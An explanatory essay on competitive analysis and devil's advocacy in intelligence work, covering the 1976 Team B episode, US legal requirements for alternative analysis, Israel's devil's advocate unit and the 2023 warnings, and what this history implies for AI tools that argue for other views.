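# What intelligence agencies' experience with competitive analysis teaches about AI tools that argue for other views

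## What competitive analysis is and what it is for

Competitive analysis means having two or more groups judge the same question separately, then comparing their conclusions. Intelligence agencies have used it since the 1970s, along with several related methods, to keep a whole organisation from settling on one wrong answer. For example, an agency judging whether one country will invade another can give the question to a second team or assign an officer to argue against the first team's draft. Forecasters and policymakers now give AI systems the same kind of job.

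Assigning a person or machine to argue the other side sometimes improves a judgment, and the practical question is when. An organisation's mainline judgment is the conclusion it would publish if nobody challenged it. This judgment is often correct, and when it is, a persuasive case against it does harm.

### The main forms

In the strict sense, competitive analysis means that rival teams assess the same question separately. In 1976, for example, a group of outside experts called Team B and the government's own analysts each assessed Soviet strategic aims. The second team does not have to disagree, and it is useful to know when both teams reach the same answer independently.

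A devil's advocate is a person, unit or program that must argue against the prevailing judgment, regardless of any view of its own. The title comes from the Vatican, which created an *advocatus diaboli* in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood, according to *Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft to Enable Homeland Security*.

A red team challenges a plan or judgment, often by reasoning as the adversary would. During the Vietnam War, CIA analysts took this approach in a report for Defense Secretary Robert McNamara on the Vietnamese communists' will to persist. (AI companies use the same phrase for people who try to make a model misbehave, which is a narrower activity.)

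A structured analytic technique (SAT) is a written step-by-step procedure meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and open to challenge. In a key assumptions check, one of the simplest, the analyst lists everything that must be true for the judgment to hold, then asks how well supported each item is. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which is more elaborate, the analyst rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. One analyst can do either alone, so both cost much less than a second team.

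### Three purposes that people confuse

People who call for more challenge may want different things from it. When US officials argued between 1973 and 1975 about creating a standing devil's advocate, some were thinking of the people who read intelligence and others of the analysts who write it.

One purpose of competitive analysis is to tell the decision-maker about a minority view. Suppose five agencies think a factory makes fertiliser and a sixth thinks it makes nerve agent. A minister who has to decide whether to bomb the factory needs to know that the sixth agency disagrees, and why. Competitive analysis has served this purpose if the minister gets a full and accurate account of the disagreement, even if the sixth agency turns out to be wrong.

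A different purpose of competitive analysis is to correct the analyst's own blind spots, and the minister may never hear that this happened. An analyst who has watched a border for ten quiet years may read every new troop movement as an exercise. A colleague who argues that an attack is coming can make the analyst look again at the same reports. Competitive analysis serves this purpose if it makes the published judgment more accurate.

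Competitive analysis can also help with outcomes that are unlikely but would be very damaging. Suppose an attack has a 5 percent chance of happening and would cause $100 million in losses, all of which a $2 million precaution would prevent. The expected loss without the precaution is $5 million, so the precaution is worth buying, even though "there will probably be no attack" is still a good forecast. A challenger who persuades people to buy it has succeeded, even if no one changes their estimate of the chance of an attack.

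A document that serves two of these purposes can mislead its readers. If a minister receives a memo that a devil's advocate wrote to test the analysts, the minister may conclude that the experts are split. Readers can also mistake a paper on a catastrophe with a 5 percent chance of happening for a prediction that it will happen.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Dissent is sincere when the dissenter holds the view, and assigned when the dissenter's role requires arguing for it. A listener should learn more from the mere fact that somebody disagrees when the dissent is sincere.

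An imaginary analyst dissents from 60 percent of the mainline judgments that are wrong and 20 percent of those that are right, so dissent is three times as likely when the mainline judgment is wrong. A listener who initially saw a 20 percent chance of error (odds of 1 to 4) should raise it to about 43 percent (odds of 3 to 4) on learning that the analyst dissents, before hearing any arguments. A devil's advocate disagrees whether the mainline judgment is right or wrong, so the disagreement alone should leave the listener's estimate at 20 percent. Only the facts and arguments the advocate brings should change it. If the advocate has searched hard and found only weak objections, the listener has some reason to trust the mainline judgment more.

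So only sincere dissent can inform a decision-maker about a minority view. Assigned dissent might still expose a blind spot or draw attention to a damaging surprise, though experiments have to test how well it does either. One advantage is that a manager can order it when nobody disagrees, or when the people who disagree are keeping quiet.

### How US law came to require alternatives

Curlee and Feinberg (2026), in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, trace the legal duty to two failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false judgment that Iraq had an active programme of weapons of mass destruction, which led many people to suspect that analysts had bent their findings to suit policy. The US Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Section 1017 gave the director 180 days to set up a process, and put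 someone in charge of it, to ensure that agencies conduct alternative analysis of the information and conclusions in their reports "as appropriate". Congress added that this is commonly called "red-team analysis", a looser use of the phrase than the one above. Section 1019 provides for a reviewer to check, among other things, whether reports include alternative analyses. The reviewer may not help to produce the reports under review.

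The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set out the detailed rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which replaced a first version from 2007 and has since been amended. The fourth of its nine tradecraft standards covers "analysis of alternatives". Under this standard, analysts should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when the uncertainty is large, the subject is complex, or an improbable event could have a large effect. For each alternative, they should address factors such as its assumptions, its likelihood and its implications for US interests. They should also list indicators, which are observable signs that would make the alternative more or less likely.

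All three purposes appear in the directive. Under the general standard on objectivity, analysts should use methods that "reveal and mitigate bias", which concerns blind spots. Under the seventh tradecraft standard, they should point out significant differences between agencies to readers. The fourth standard covers improbable but serious events. But the current text does not mention devil's advocates, red teams or rival teams, and it no longer encourages structured analytic techniques, as the 2007 version did. An analyst can comply by writing a paragraph on one other hypothesis, without anyone having to argue for it.

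CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a training manual, describes the methods. Most writers cite the March 2009 edition, but the CIA's analysis school had an earlier one, since DIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, is a companion volume to it. The CIA primer opens with the "mind-set" challenge of complex events, incomplete and ambiguous information, and the limits of the human mind. This opening is about blind spots, but the primer's four "contrarian" techniques have a broader scope: devil's advocacy, Team A/Team B (a debate between two opposed views), high-impact/low-probability analysis, and "What If?" analysis, in which the analyst assumes that a surprising event has happened and works out how it could have come about.

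Curlee and Feinberg, harsh critics of ODNI, credit Directive 203 with making it somewhat easier for readers to compare reports from agencies that reach different conclusions, though this is their judgment and they give no measurements. Congress has kept changing the requirements. In December 2025 it amended the provision on reviews, *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* (2004), to add a yearly survey of intelligence staff about analytic objectivity and end the yearly briefings to Congress on the reviews' findings. A 2022 law requiring yearly training on the directive will lapse in December 2027 unless Congress renews it, but the directive now has its own training requirement.

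Staffing is a more immediate problem. The National Intelligence Council produces National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the US agencies' joint formal judgments on major questions. Curlee and Feinberg report that in mid-2026 the acting director dismissed at least 21 of the council's career staff, and in July The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a wholesale hollowing out of the council. By November a new director, Jay Clayton, was asking some former staff of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to return, according to an NBC News report relayed by Political Wire (2026) in *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts*. Later that month, Intelligence Online (2026) reported in *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* that the CIA was reluctant to lend analysts to the council.

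### Scoring a forecast

If a forecast is given as a probability, anyone can check later whether dissent improved it. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 every time.

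Now suppose a devil's advocate talks the forecaster down from 0.8 to 0.6. The two possible scores become 0.16 and 0.36. The advocate has cost the forecaster 0.12 if the event happens and saved 0.28 if it does not, and over many such questions the advice pays only if the events happen less than 70 percent of the time. So an advocate who pulls down every confident forecast by this much will help a badly overconfident forecaster and hurt one with good calibration. (Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 80 percent, about 80 percent happen.)

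Intelligence reports mostly express probabilities in words, but Directive 203 ties the words to ranges. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. A reviewer can use those ranges to score an old report approximately.

The Brier score is a poor way to judge forecasts of unlikely disasters. Raising the probability of an attack from 1 to 5 percent changes the score for a year without an attack from 0.0001 to 0.0025, a difference too small to notice in an average. Yet in the example of the precaution above, the same change raises the expected loss from 1 to 5, which makes spending 2 on the precaution worthwhile.

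### What AI perspective tools are for

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a particular person or type of person, such as the finance minister of a heavily indebted country. The model then produces text that its training makes likely for such a speaker, though no finance minister takes part. A perspective tool is an AI system that people ask for views other than their own or the prevailing one, and a persona prompt is the simplest way to build one. Its disagreement is assigned dissent, since it comes from the instruction.

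*Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, contains one of the more detailed proposals, called "scenario planning on tap". Human scenario planning needs workshops and a lot of expert time. In Forethought's version, a user types in a situation and a possible intervention (the example concerns California seceding from the United States). The system helps the user settle the details and identifies the main actors and forces. It then simulates each actor's decisions over time, like those of players in a role-playing game, while a "game master" program determines their effects. After hundreds of runs, it reports how often each outcome occurred and where a small change could have changed the result. Forethought would also like it to flag improbable scenarios with large consequences.

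Forethought thinks a basic version is already feasible and could be useful even without strong validation, because the point of scenario planning has always been to broaden people's thinking. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to reveal blind spots and avoid damaging surprises. But the output includes likelihoods, which users will be tempted to read as forecasts. If every run uses the same model and game master, several hundred runs are closer to one opinion with random variation than to several hundred opinions, and the percentages mainly reflect that model's assumptions. Forethought acknowledges much of this. It says that a bias in the game master would affect everything that follows, that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and that tests on past events cannot fully distinguish real insight from a coherent story. It also warns that trusting such tools too much could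 lead to bad decisions, and recommends publishing where they perform well and badly.

### Kinds of evidence

There are five kinds of evidence on when assigned disagreement helps. Case histories show what happens in a real organisation with real stakes, including what leaders do with a dissent, but not what the organisation would have concluded without the challenge. Historians also tend to choose famous failures. Reviews of finished reports and surveys of analysts cover more ordinary work. They can show how often analysts use a technique and whether the reports that use it are better, but not whether the technique made them better, because careful analysts may both write better reports and use more techniques.

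Controlled trials avoid that problem by assigning analysts to a technique at random, usually for a few hours and on an invented case. Laboratory studies of dissent can compare a sincere dissenter with an assigned one who makes the same argument, but most use groups of strangers with little to lose. Experiments with AI models are cheap enough to repeat thousands of times, but their results apply to particular models, which developers replace within months. When the questions concern past events, the answers may also have been in the model's training text.

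## Team B and the Soviet estimates of 1976

In the mid-1970s, the US intelligence agencies wrote a yearly National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11-3/8, on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. In 1976 three groups of outside experts studied the same evidence and wrote their own reports. One group looked at how accurately Soviet missiles could hit their targets, another at how well Soviet air defences could stop low-flying bombers, and the third at what Soviet leaders wanted their nuclear forces for. All three were officially "B Teams", but "Team B" now usually means the group on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

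The three groups had the same sponsor and rules, and worked over the same few months. The missile and air-defence teams had useful exchanges with the agencies' analysts, but Team B did not. Few case histories of intelligence allow such a comparison.

### The board's complaint and Colby's reply

The idea came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders that reviewed intelligence for the White House. In August 1975, its chairman, George W. Anderson Jr., told President Ford that the previous year's estimate was seriously misleading and complacent (Anderson, 1975, *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr*). The agencies had judged it extremely unlikely that Soviet leaders would conclude within the next ten years that they could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Anderson thought this judgment often relied on flimsy evidence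 about the accuracy of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the safety of US missile submarines, and the ability of US bombers to get through Soviet defenses.

He complained that the drafters had averaged the best and worst cases for missile accuracy, although the data could readily support either. He estimated that a plausible, more accurate figure would mean an almost tenfold increase in explosive effect on the target. Close to an explosion, blast pressure falls roughly with the cube of distance, so halving a warhead's miss distance increases the damage to a missile silo about as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. The dispute was therefore over a factor of about two in how far Soviet missiles landed from their targets.

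Anderson's main remedy was to have separate teams analyse the most critical questions. He also suggested that the agencies make their best case that the country faced a serious problem, and then their best case that it did not. The 1976 rules did not provide for this pair of cases.

The White House staff drafted an experiment on only two topics, missile accuracy and anti-submarine warfare. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, had earlier proposed his own challenge procedure but resisted this one. Carver (1975) circulated Colby's reply to Ford in *DCI Comments on NSC Staff and PFIAB Proposals*. Colby found it hard to see how an ad hoc group could produce a more thorough assessment than the agencies, which already consulted outside experts. He granted that such a group could describe what the Soviets might do, but he thought intelligence officers also had a duty to tell readers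 what the Soviets were unlikely to do. He added that the agency chiefs had just spent a full day on the new estimate, including adversary debate on seven critical areas, and suggested that the critics read it before changing anything.

The board read the estimate and was still unhappy. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* shows that the board discussed the estimate's key judgments with Colby's staff that December. In April 1976, after George Bush had replaced Colby, the board proposed the experiment again. In May the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending, which hurt the estimators' reputation. According to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told Ford that the agencies had underestimated Soviet spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, so the estimated size of Soviet forces was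 unchanged. Eight days later Bush approved the draft rules for the experiment with a handwritten note that read "let her fly!! OK."

### The rules and the choice of members

Leo Cherne, who had succeeded Anderson as the board's chairman, set out twelve rules in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (Cherne)*. Those on procedure were careful. Each B Team would work alone, with all the information that the agencies' own analysts (the A Team) had, and both sides would finish their drafts at the same time. They would then exchange drafts and meet to defend their evidence before "peers equally well versed in the technical details". Each side could revise its draft and would comment in writing on the other's revision. Cherne stated twice that the discussions were not meant to produce a compromise. The agency chiefs would study the whole package, selected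 readers would get the B Teams' reports in a separate volume, and a panel of senior officials would review the experiment.

The rule on membership was much looser. Members had to be experts, hold security clearances and have no part in writing the estimate, but a team did not have to include a range of opinion. Bush was to choose the members in consultation with the board's committee on estimates, so the people who had complained about the estimate helped to choose them.

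Cherne described the purpose as generating "possible alternative descriptions" of Soviet activities, which could have made them look more or less threatening. By December the purpose had narrowed, and the introduction to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) describes the task as finding out whether a good case could be made that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the agencies believed. It also states that the organisers deliberately chose members known to take a "more somber view" than the agencies' consensus. The members included two retired generals, Daniel Graham and John Vogt, and the advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. The team had twelve weeks, which it called clearly insufficient.

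According to the minutes in CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), Pipes remarked on 18 August that the team's mandate had no fixed definition and that this was perhaps just as well. The members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed, five days before their library of documents was due to be complete, that the NIE rested on unwarranted assumptions, for example that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. Several of them knew the earlier estimates well, so they may have had good grounds for this opinion, but they did not start by treating the question as open. There was some argument in September, when Vogt disputed Graham's account of Soviet thinking and said that the Soviets would rather avoid war. General Jasper Welch, another adviser, warned that the team had to watch for mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming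 that an adversary thinks as you do.

Team B's members believed what they wrote, but the organisers had picked them for those beliefs. Readers could therefore learn no more from the mere fact that Team B disagreed than from a devil's advocate's disagreement.

### Why the meetings went differently

The fullest review of the episode is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The two sides met formally three times after exchanging drafts. The committee found the technical discussions the most rewarding. They involved "mutual give-and-take", the two technical teams clearly made a constructive contribution, and Team B offered some useful criticism. There was little give-and-take on the broader issues.

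One explanation is that people can test a claim about missile accuracy. When the three teams compared notes on 9 September, Roland Herbst of the accuracy team said that accuracy depended on the quality of the guidance system, and that nobody had data on the systems in the two newest large missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. His group still believed that Soviet instruments were better than the NIE assumed. An analyst who disagreed could still agree with Herbst about which measurement was missing. Members of the air-defence team also disagreed with each other at the meeting. James Drake said that Soviet exercises put less emphasis on low-altitude defence than the team would have expected, and Charles Lerch answered that such exercises were becoming more common.

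It was much harder to say what would have changed Team B's mind. Its members reasoned that Soviet leaders had to mean what they told their own officials, and that anything different they said privately to Westerners was intended to influence foreign opinion. Under that rule, a reassuring remark to a foreigner could never count as evidence. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the team treated missing evidence in a similar way. The agencies had seen no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without sound, and Team B found this ominous.

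The Senate committee put more weight on how the exercise was run. It thought the choice of members had predetermined Team B's result, and that the monitoring of Team B was "fairly loose". The board and Bush had agreed that the team would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but it spent much of its effort criticising much older estimates. The agencies' analysts therefore had little to compare with their own draft, whose discussion of Soviet objectives was too brief to be useful. The committee also blamed the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate outsiders, although Cherne's rules had promised a meeting of peers.

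All these differences pushed the same way, so three teams are too few to separate their effects. But the subject would probably have caused trouble under any rules, because the agencies could not settle it among themselves. In the finished 1976 estimate, the military intelligence services dissented on one side, writing that the Soviet buildup served an effort to dominate the world, and the State Department dissented on the other. Garthoff found the same three-way split in the 1980 estimate, when there was no Team B, over whether the Soviets hoped to be able to win a nuclear war. Shortly after the experiment, the agencies tried another format in NIE 11-4-77, a new estimate on Soviet objectives. Bush explained in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush)* that it set out two general lines of argument to help the reader understand the disagreement "rather than to resolve it",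 and noted that there was very little hard evidence on the question.

### The leaks and the effect on the estimate

The team wanted people outside the government to read its report. At its meeting on 2 December, Pipes reported that the CIA had refused to declassify it. The members considered publishing articles without secret information, and Pipes raised the Freedom of Information Act. Wolfowitz worried that somebody would leak selected passages to discredit the team.

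On 26 December the *New York Times* described Team B's conclusions. The Senate committee called the leaked accounts garbled and one-sided, and could not find out who was responsible. It also rejected the article's claim that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees". CIA staff wrote in notes for a briefing by the director that Team B had little effect on the harsh tone of the 1976 estimates, and that the weight of evidence had changed the agencies' views. The CIA had an obvious interest in saying so, but Garthoff also thinks the direct effect was small. He says Team B made some of the CIA's statements about Soviet objectives more cautious and encouraged Air Force intelligence chiefs who already agreed with it.

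### The Senate committee and three senators

The committee thought outside review of the estimates was legitimate and wanted it to continue. But it recommended that future panels be "broadly representative" and that whoever commissioned them monitor them more strictly. It considered panels with a single perspective undesirable, "whether 'hard' or 'soft'". It also thought the exercise had wrongly portrayed the agencies as doves, when their analysts held a broad range of views. Finally, it recommended replacing the individual officers in charge of estimates with a group that would review drafts together. Colby had abolished such a body, the Office of National Estimates, in 1973. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* places Team B within these longer changes in how the agencies produced estimates.

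The committee did not try to judge whether Team B or the agencies were right about the Soviet Union. Three of its members published separate views.

Gary Hart, a Democrat, called competitive analysis "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate. He argued that the board considered the estimates deficient because it disagreed with their conclusions. He wrote that the normal process already allowed dissent and that the Defense Department had more people on the 1976 A Team than either the CIA or the State Department. He accepted that worst-case analysis had its uses but did not want it to become the main content of an estimate. He thought the exercise had intimidated people with more balanced opinions.

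Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, defended the choice of members. The experiment was meant to find out why earlier estimates had been so misleading, so he thought it sensible to recruit people who had disagreed with them. He argued that a similar exercise in 1962 would have recruited sceptics of the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist, and that those members would have been just as unrepresentative but right. People who dislike a panel's findings, he added, will always call it biased. He thought the fair test was which line of argument had best predicted and explained recent events, and that the NIEs of the past dozen years had mostly failed it. He also observed that Team B's view, heresy a year before, had become respectable in Washington.

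Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, attacked the committee's decision not to judge the substance of the estimates. He wrote that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so nobody can judge the quality of two opposing estimates without deciding which is nearer the truth. By his account, the agencies had first said that the Soviets would not try to match the number of US missiles, then that they would not far exceed it, and then that they would not seek decisive superiority, while dissenters were confined to small footnotes. He also argued that the agencies measured Soviet forces by the American doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which each side deters the other because neither could survive a nuclear war, although Soviet military writers rejected that doctrine. Wallop denied that Pipes had reached his conclusions before seeing the data. He wanted more separate teams,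 each making the best case it could from the evidence.

An official review gave the defenders some support. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft by the director's staff, examined estimates back to 1960. The reviewers wrote that Team B's alternative view was "asserted, not documented", and they found the charge that the agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet aims far too simple. They could not substantiate the claim that drafters had shaped judgments to suit US policy. But they agreed that past estimates had suffered from mirror-imaging, and that the agencies had put too little work into Soviet military writings and other "soft" evidence. Team B had also complained that the estimates compared US and Soviet strength without supporting analysis, and the reviewers found reasonable support for about half of such comparisons in several recent estimates.

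Team B was better at criticizing the agencies' methods than at forecasting. Moynihan's and Wallop's arguments are good reasons to let harsh critics read the files, but weaker reasons to trust those critics' predictions. Wallop was right that the predictions have to be checked against events.

### What people learned later

Garthoff, who had worked on the estimates and on arms control, made the most detailed comparison. He concluded that almost all of Team B's criticisms of the NIE proved wrong, and that the errors always exaggerated the danger. His figures also show that the agencies made large errors.

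| Question | Team B in 1976 | The agencies' estimates | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers built by early 1984 | Perhaps 500 | Mainly for use near Soviet borders | 235, and the Soviets used them in that role |
| Accuracy of the SS-18 and SS-19 | Better than the NIEs allowed | Lower than Team B believed | Team B overestimated it |
| SS-16 mobile missiles | Production would continue, and the Soviets could convert SS-20s into ICBMs | A small programme | The Soviets deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s |
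| Economic limits on the military | None so far, and unlikely in the foreseeable future | Some limits, but from spending figures about half the true level | Soviet leaders had just slowed military spending, and kept it slow for nine years |
| Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 | Not covered | Up to 500 (estimate of 1957) | 4 |
| Soviet ICBMs in mid-1970 | Noted that the agencies had guessed too low | 400 to 700 (estimate of 1964) | 1,371 |

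The Backfire was a medium-range bomber, and the dispute was over whether the Soviet Union meant to use it against the United States. Team B fairly listed the evidence against such a plan: few tanker aircraft, little practice at refuelling in the air, short training missions and bases poorly placed for such attacks. But it also pointed out that the US Air Force treated its own FB-111 as a strategic bomber even though it had a shorter range. Team B was inferring Soviet plans from American practice, the same mistake it had accused the agencies of making.

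Both sides were partly right about the Soviet economy. Team B was correct that the agencies had greatly underestimated the cost of Soviet defence, and it treated the corrected figure as proof that the military took priority over everything else. But as Rumsfeld had told Ford, the correction did not mean that Soviet forces were larger. The Soviet Union was paying about twice as much as the agencies had thought for the same weapons, which was at least as good a reason to expect economic strain as to conclude that the military came first.

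The technical team on missile accuracy seems to have been no nearer the truth. Herbst's group believed that Soviet guidance was better than the NIE assumed, but Garthoff found that Team B had overestimated accuracy and contributed to unwarranted fears of a "window of vulnerability", a period when a Soviet first strike might destroy the US land-based missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) adds that even a real ability to threaten those missiles would probably have brought the Soviet Union no tangible political gain, because the result of an attack was so uncertain. The Senate committee had praised the technical teams for the quality of the exchange, but a good exchange can still produce a wrong estimate, especially when both sides lack the same crucial data.

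Claims about intentions are harder to check. Team B wrote that within ten years the Soviets "may well expect" to reach enough superiority to allow direct military challenges to vital Western interests. Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament. That counts against Team B, but "may well" states no probability, so nobody can give the forecast a Brier score. Garthoff and the 1977 reviewers also disagree about Soviet doctrine. Garthoff says it can be shown that there was evidence of Soviet leaders accepting mutual deterrence. The reviewers thought Soviet leaders had toyed with a doctrine of assured destruction under Nikita Khrushchev and dropped it in the mid-1960s.

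Team B still has defenders. *Team B*, an article written ten years later, presents the episode as part of a shift in American strategic thinking away from mutual assured destruction. That may be true, but a change in American thinking doesn't show whether Team B correctly judged what Soviet leaders believed. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy reprinted parts of the report with an introduction crediting it with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat. The excerpt omits Team B's statement that the organisers had chosen its members for their sombre views.

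### What a balanced panel might have found

Nobody gave the question of Soviet objectives to a second outside panel in 1976, so we cannot know what a mixed group would have written. It might have kept Team B's criticism of mirror-imaging and dropped the forecasts. It might also have split three ways, as the agencies did, or agreed on something too vague to be useful. Garthoff thinks the country needed "a more imaginative and far-seeing 'Team C'", but he wrote that knowing how the Cold War had ended, and few people in 1976 would have known whom to put on such a team.

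The number of Team B's mistakes is weaker evidence about one-sided panels than it seems. The report contains ten papers on separate Soviet programmes, and all ten find that the agencies had underestimated or neglected something. If the same few people wrote all ten from the same view of Soviet motives, the mistakes are closer to one repeated error than to ten independent ones. They show that this panel was wrong about the Soviet Union, but not how often one-sided panels are wrong.

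Mistakes change direction, which is a problem for the rule suggested by Moynihan's missile-gap example, that agencies should recruit critics who disagreed with the last mistake. The agencies greatly overestimated Soviet missile numbers from 1957 to 1961, then underestimated them for most of the 1960s. By 1970 their projections included the number the Soviet Union eventually reached, but the range was too wide to be of much use. One participant in the joint meeting of the B Teams described the errors as a cycle in which underestimation followed overestimation. Team B conceded that the estimates had become more realistic in the previous two years. Its organisers had therefore chosen people to correct an error that was already shrinking, and Garthoff judges that the estimates of this period and later mostly overstated the threat.

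Anderson's neglected suggestion would have avoided this problem because it asked for the best case in both directions. The presidential commission that investigated the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons similarly cautioned in 2005 that contrarian groups must not always take a harder line than the mainline judgment. If analysts know which way the challengers will argue, they can protect themselves by shifting their own estimates in that direction beforehand.

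The name "Team A/Team B" has outlasted the 1976 procedure. The CIA's training manual uses it for a debating exercise, and Richards Heuer, the retired CIA officer who devised analysis of competing hypotheses, objected. He argued that the 1976 exercise was a public fight between long-standing opponents and that analysts learning to debate should not take it as their model.

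## Permanent devil's advocates in Washington, Israel and the Netherlands

Team B worked for a few months and disbanded. Some intelligence services have instead made dissent a permanent job, so that someone is already arguing the other side when the prevailing judgment is wrong. The idea gained support after 6 October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and surprised Israeli and American intelligence. In a bulletin dated that day, the CIA wrote that neither side seemed bent on starting a war, and that an attack would be suicidal for Syria's normally cautious president.

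### The American proposal of 1973 to 1975

William Colby had been Director of Central Intelligence for about a month when the war began. He accepted Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's view that the agencies had lacked good interpretation more than facts. He told Kissinger that they would somehow have to build an automatic challenge to the consensus into their work. Colby's staff liked the principle, noting in a list of recommendations that "everyone wants a challenge mechanism," but they predicted a quarrel about how it would work.

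General Daniel Graham, later a member of Team B, was then Colby's deputy for coordinating the agencies. In January 1974 he had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. He also suggested writing a dissent for estimates that the agencies passed unanimously year after year, and printing it in an annex, clearly labelled as artificial.

In November 1974 Colby's staff finished a study of whether a standing devil's advocate was feasible. They had mainly interviewed current and former managers of the offices that produced intelligence, whose work the advocate would challenge. Most opposed the idea. Their practical objections were that many papers had tight deadlines and that managers disagreed about whether an advocate would help more before or after a draft was written. Many also thought that analysts and their supervisors should question judgments at every stage of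 ordinary work, which would leave little for a separate office to do.

Another objection, to the role itself, was that an advocate takes increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is only a role (psychologists later studied role-played dissent in laboratory experiments). One of the national intelligence officers, the senior officials in charge of estimates, asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an advocate's paper. If the agencies had no grounds for thinking the advocate was right, they could only hand over the paper and ask the reader to worry about it. George Carver, who supervised these officers, expected such papers to confuse policymakers. Even the sceptics accepted the use of an advocate for judgments that would have very serious consequences if wrong.

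The study described many possible forms, from an occasional outside challenger to an office as large as the whole staff of national intelligence officers. It reported that managers were generally most willing to accept the options least likely to have a real effect, though this was an impression from the interviews, not a measurement. If that impression is right, an agency that adopts whatever form of challenge its analysts welcome will probably choose a weak one.

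Richard Shryock, who headed the division that wrote the study, thought people were arguing about the form of the office before they had agreed on its purpose. He thought an advocate's main aim should be to help analysts rather than to present dissent to policymakers. He named three occupational hazards that an advocate should counter. Analysts have preconceptions, they grow more confident by agreeing with one another (which he called reinforcing consensus), and they suffer from a "current intelligence syndrome", in which following each day's reports makes it hard to notice a slow change. His ideal advocate was therefore an outsider who would contribute a different perspective rather than greater knowledge. This person would have different preconceptions, would not be committed to the analysts' consensus and would not read all the new intelligence.

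Carver replied in a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy" that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it is rash to assume they always are. In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, proposed a compromise in which Carver's office would appoint a devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong. The advocate would be a senior officer who followed the paper from start to finish and also sought out real dissenters in the agencies and represented their views. There is no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

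### Israel's unit and its powers

Israel, which had lost more than 2,600 soldiers in the war, did create a standing unit. The Agranat Commission, the state inquiry into the surprise attack, recommended a way to encourage critical thinking inside military intelligence, the army directorate that produces Israel's main strategic assessments. Shlomo Gazit, the directorate's new head, set up a review or control department. Israelis call it the Devil's Advocate, or *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

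Since the mid-1980s the department's chief has reported directly to the head of military intelligence, rather than through the managers of the analysts it criticises. The department writes papers against the prevailing assessment, sends them to commanders and ministers, and argues its case in assessment meetings. It later began to review how analysts work as well as what they conclude. A separate procedure, "Different Opinion", is meant to let an officer of any rank send a dissent to higher levels.

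On paper this is close to what Colby had wanted. In early 2023 the head of military intelligence wrote in the introduction to a book about the department that the directorate had largely absorbed the lessons of 1973.

### The four warnings of September 2023

On 7 October 2023 fighters from Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The head of the devil's advocate unit had warned in September that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. The fullest English account is The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a Channel 12 report quoting a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, after the attack. By his account, he circulated notes on 21 and 26 September, spoke at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment session on the 26th, and repeated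 his case on the 27th in a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence.

The four warnings were therefore one argument, repeated within a week. The officer disputed the belief that Hamas wanted quiet. His two main reasons were that Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and that the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. Both developments were bad for Hamas, so the reasoning was sensible. But the quoted passages give no date, place or method of attack. Israel had fought several short rounds with armed groups in Gaza since 2021, mostly with rockets and air strikes, and "a confrontation" could have meant another. Even a commander who believed the warnings would have had little reason to expect a mass invasion.

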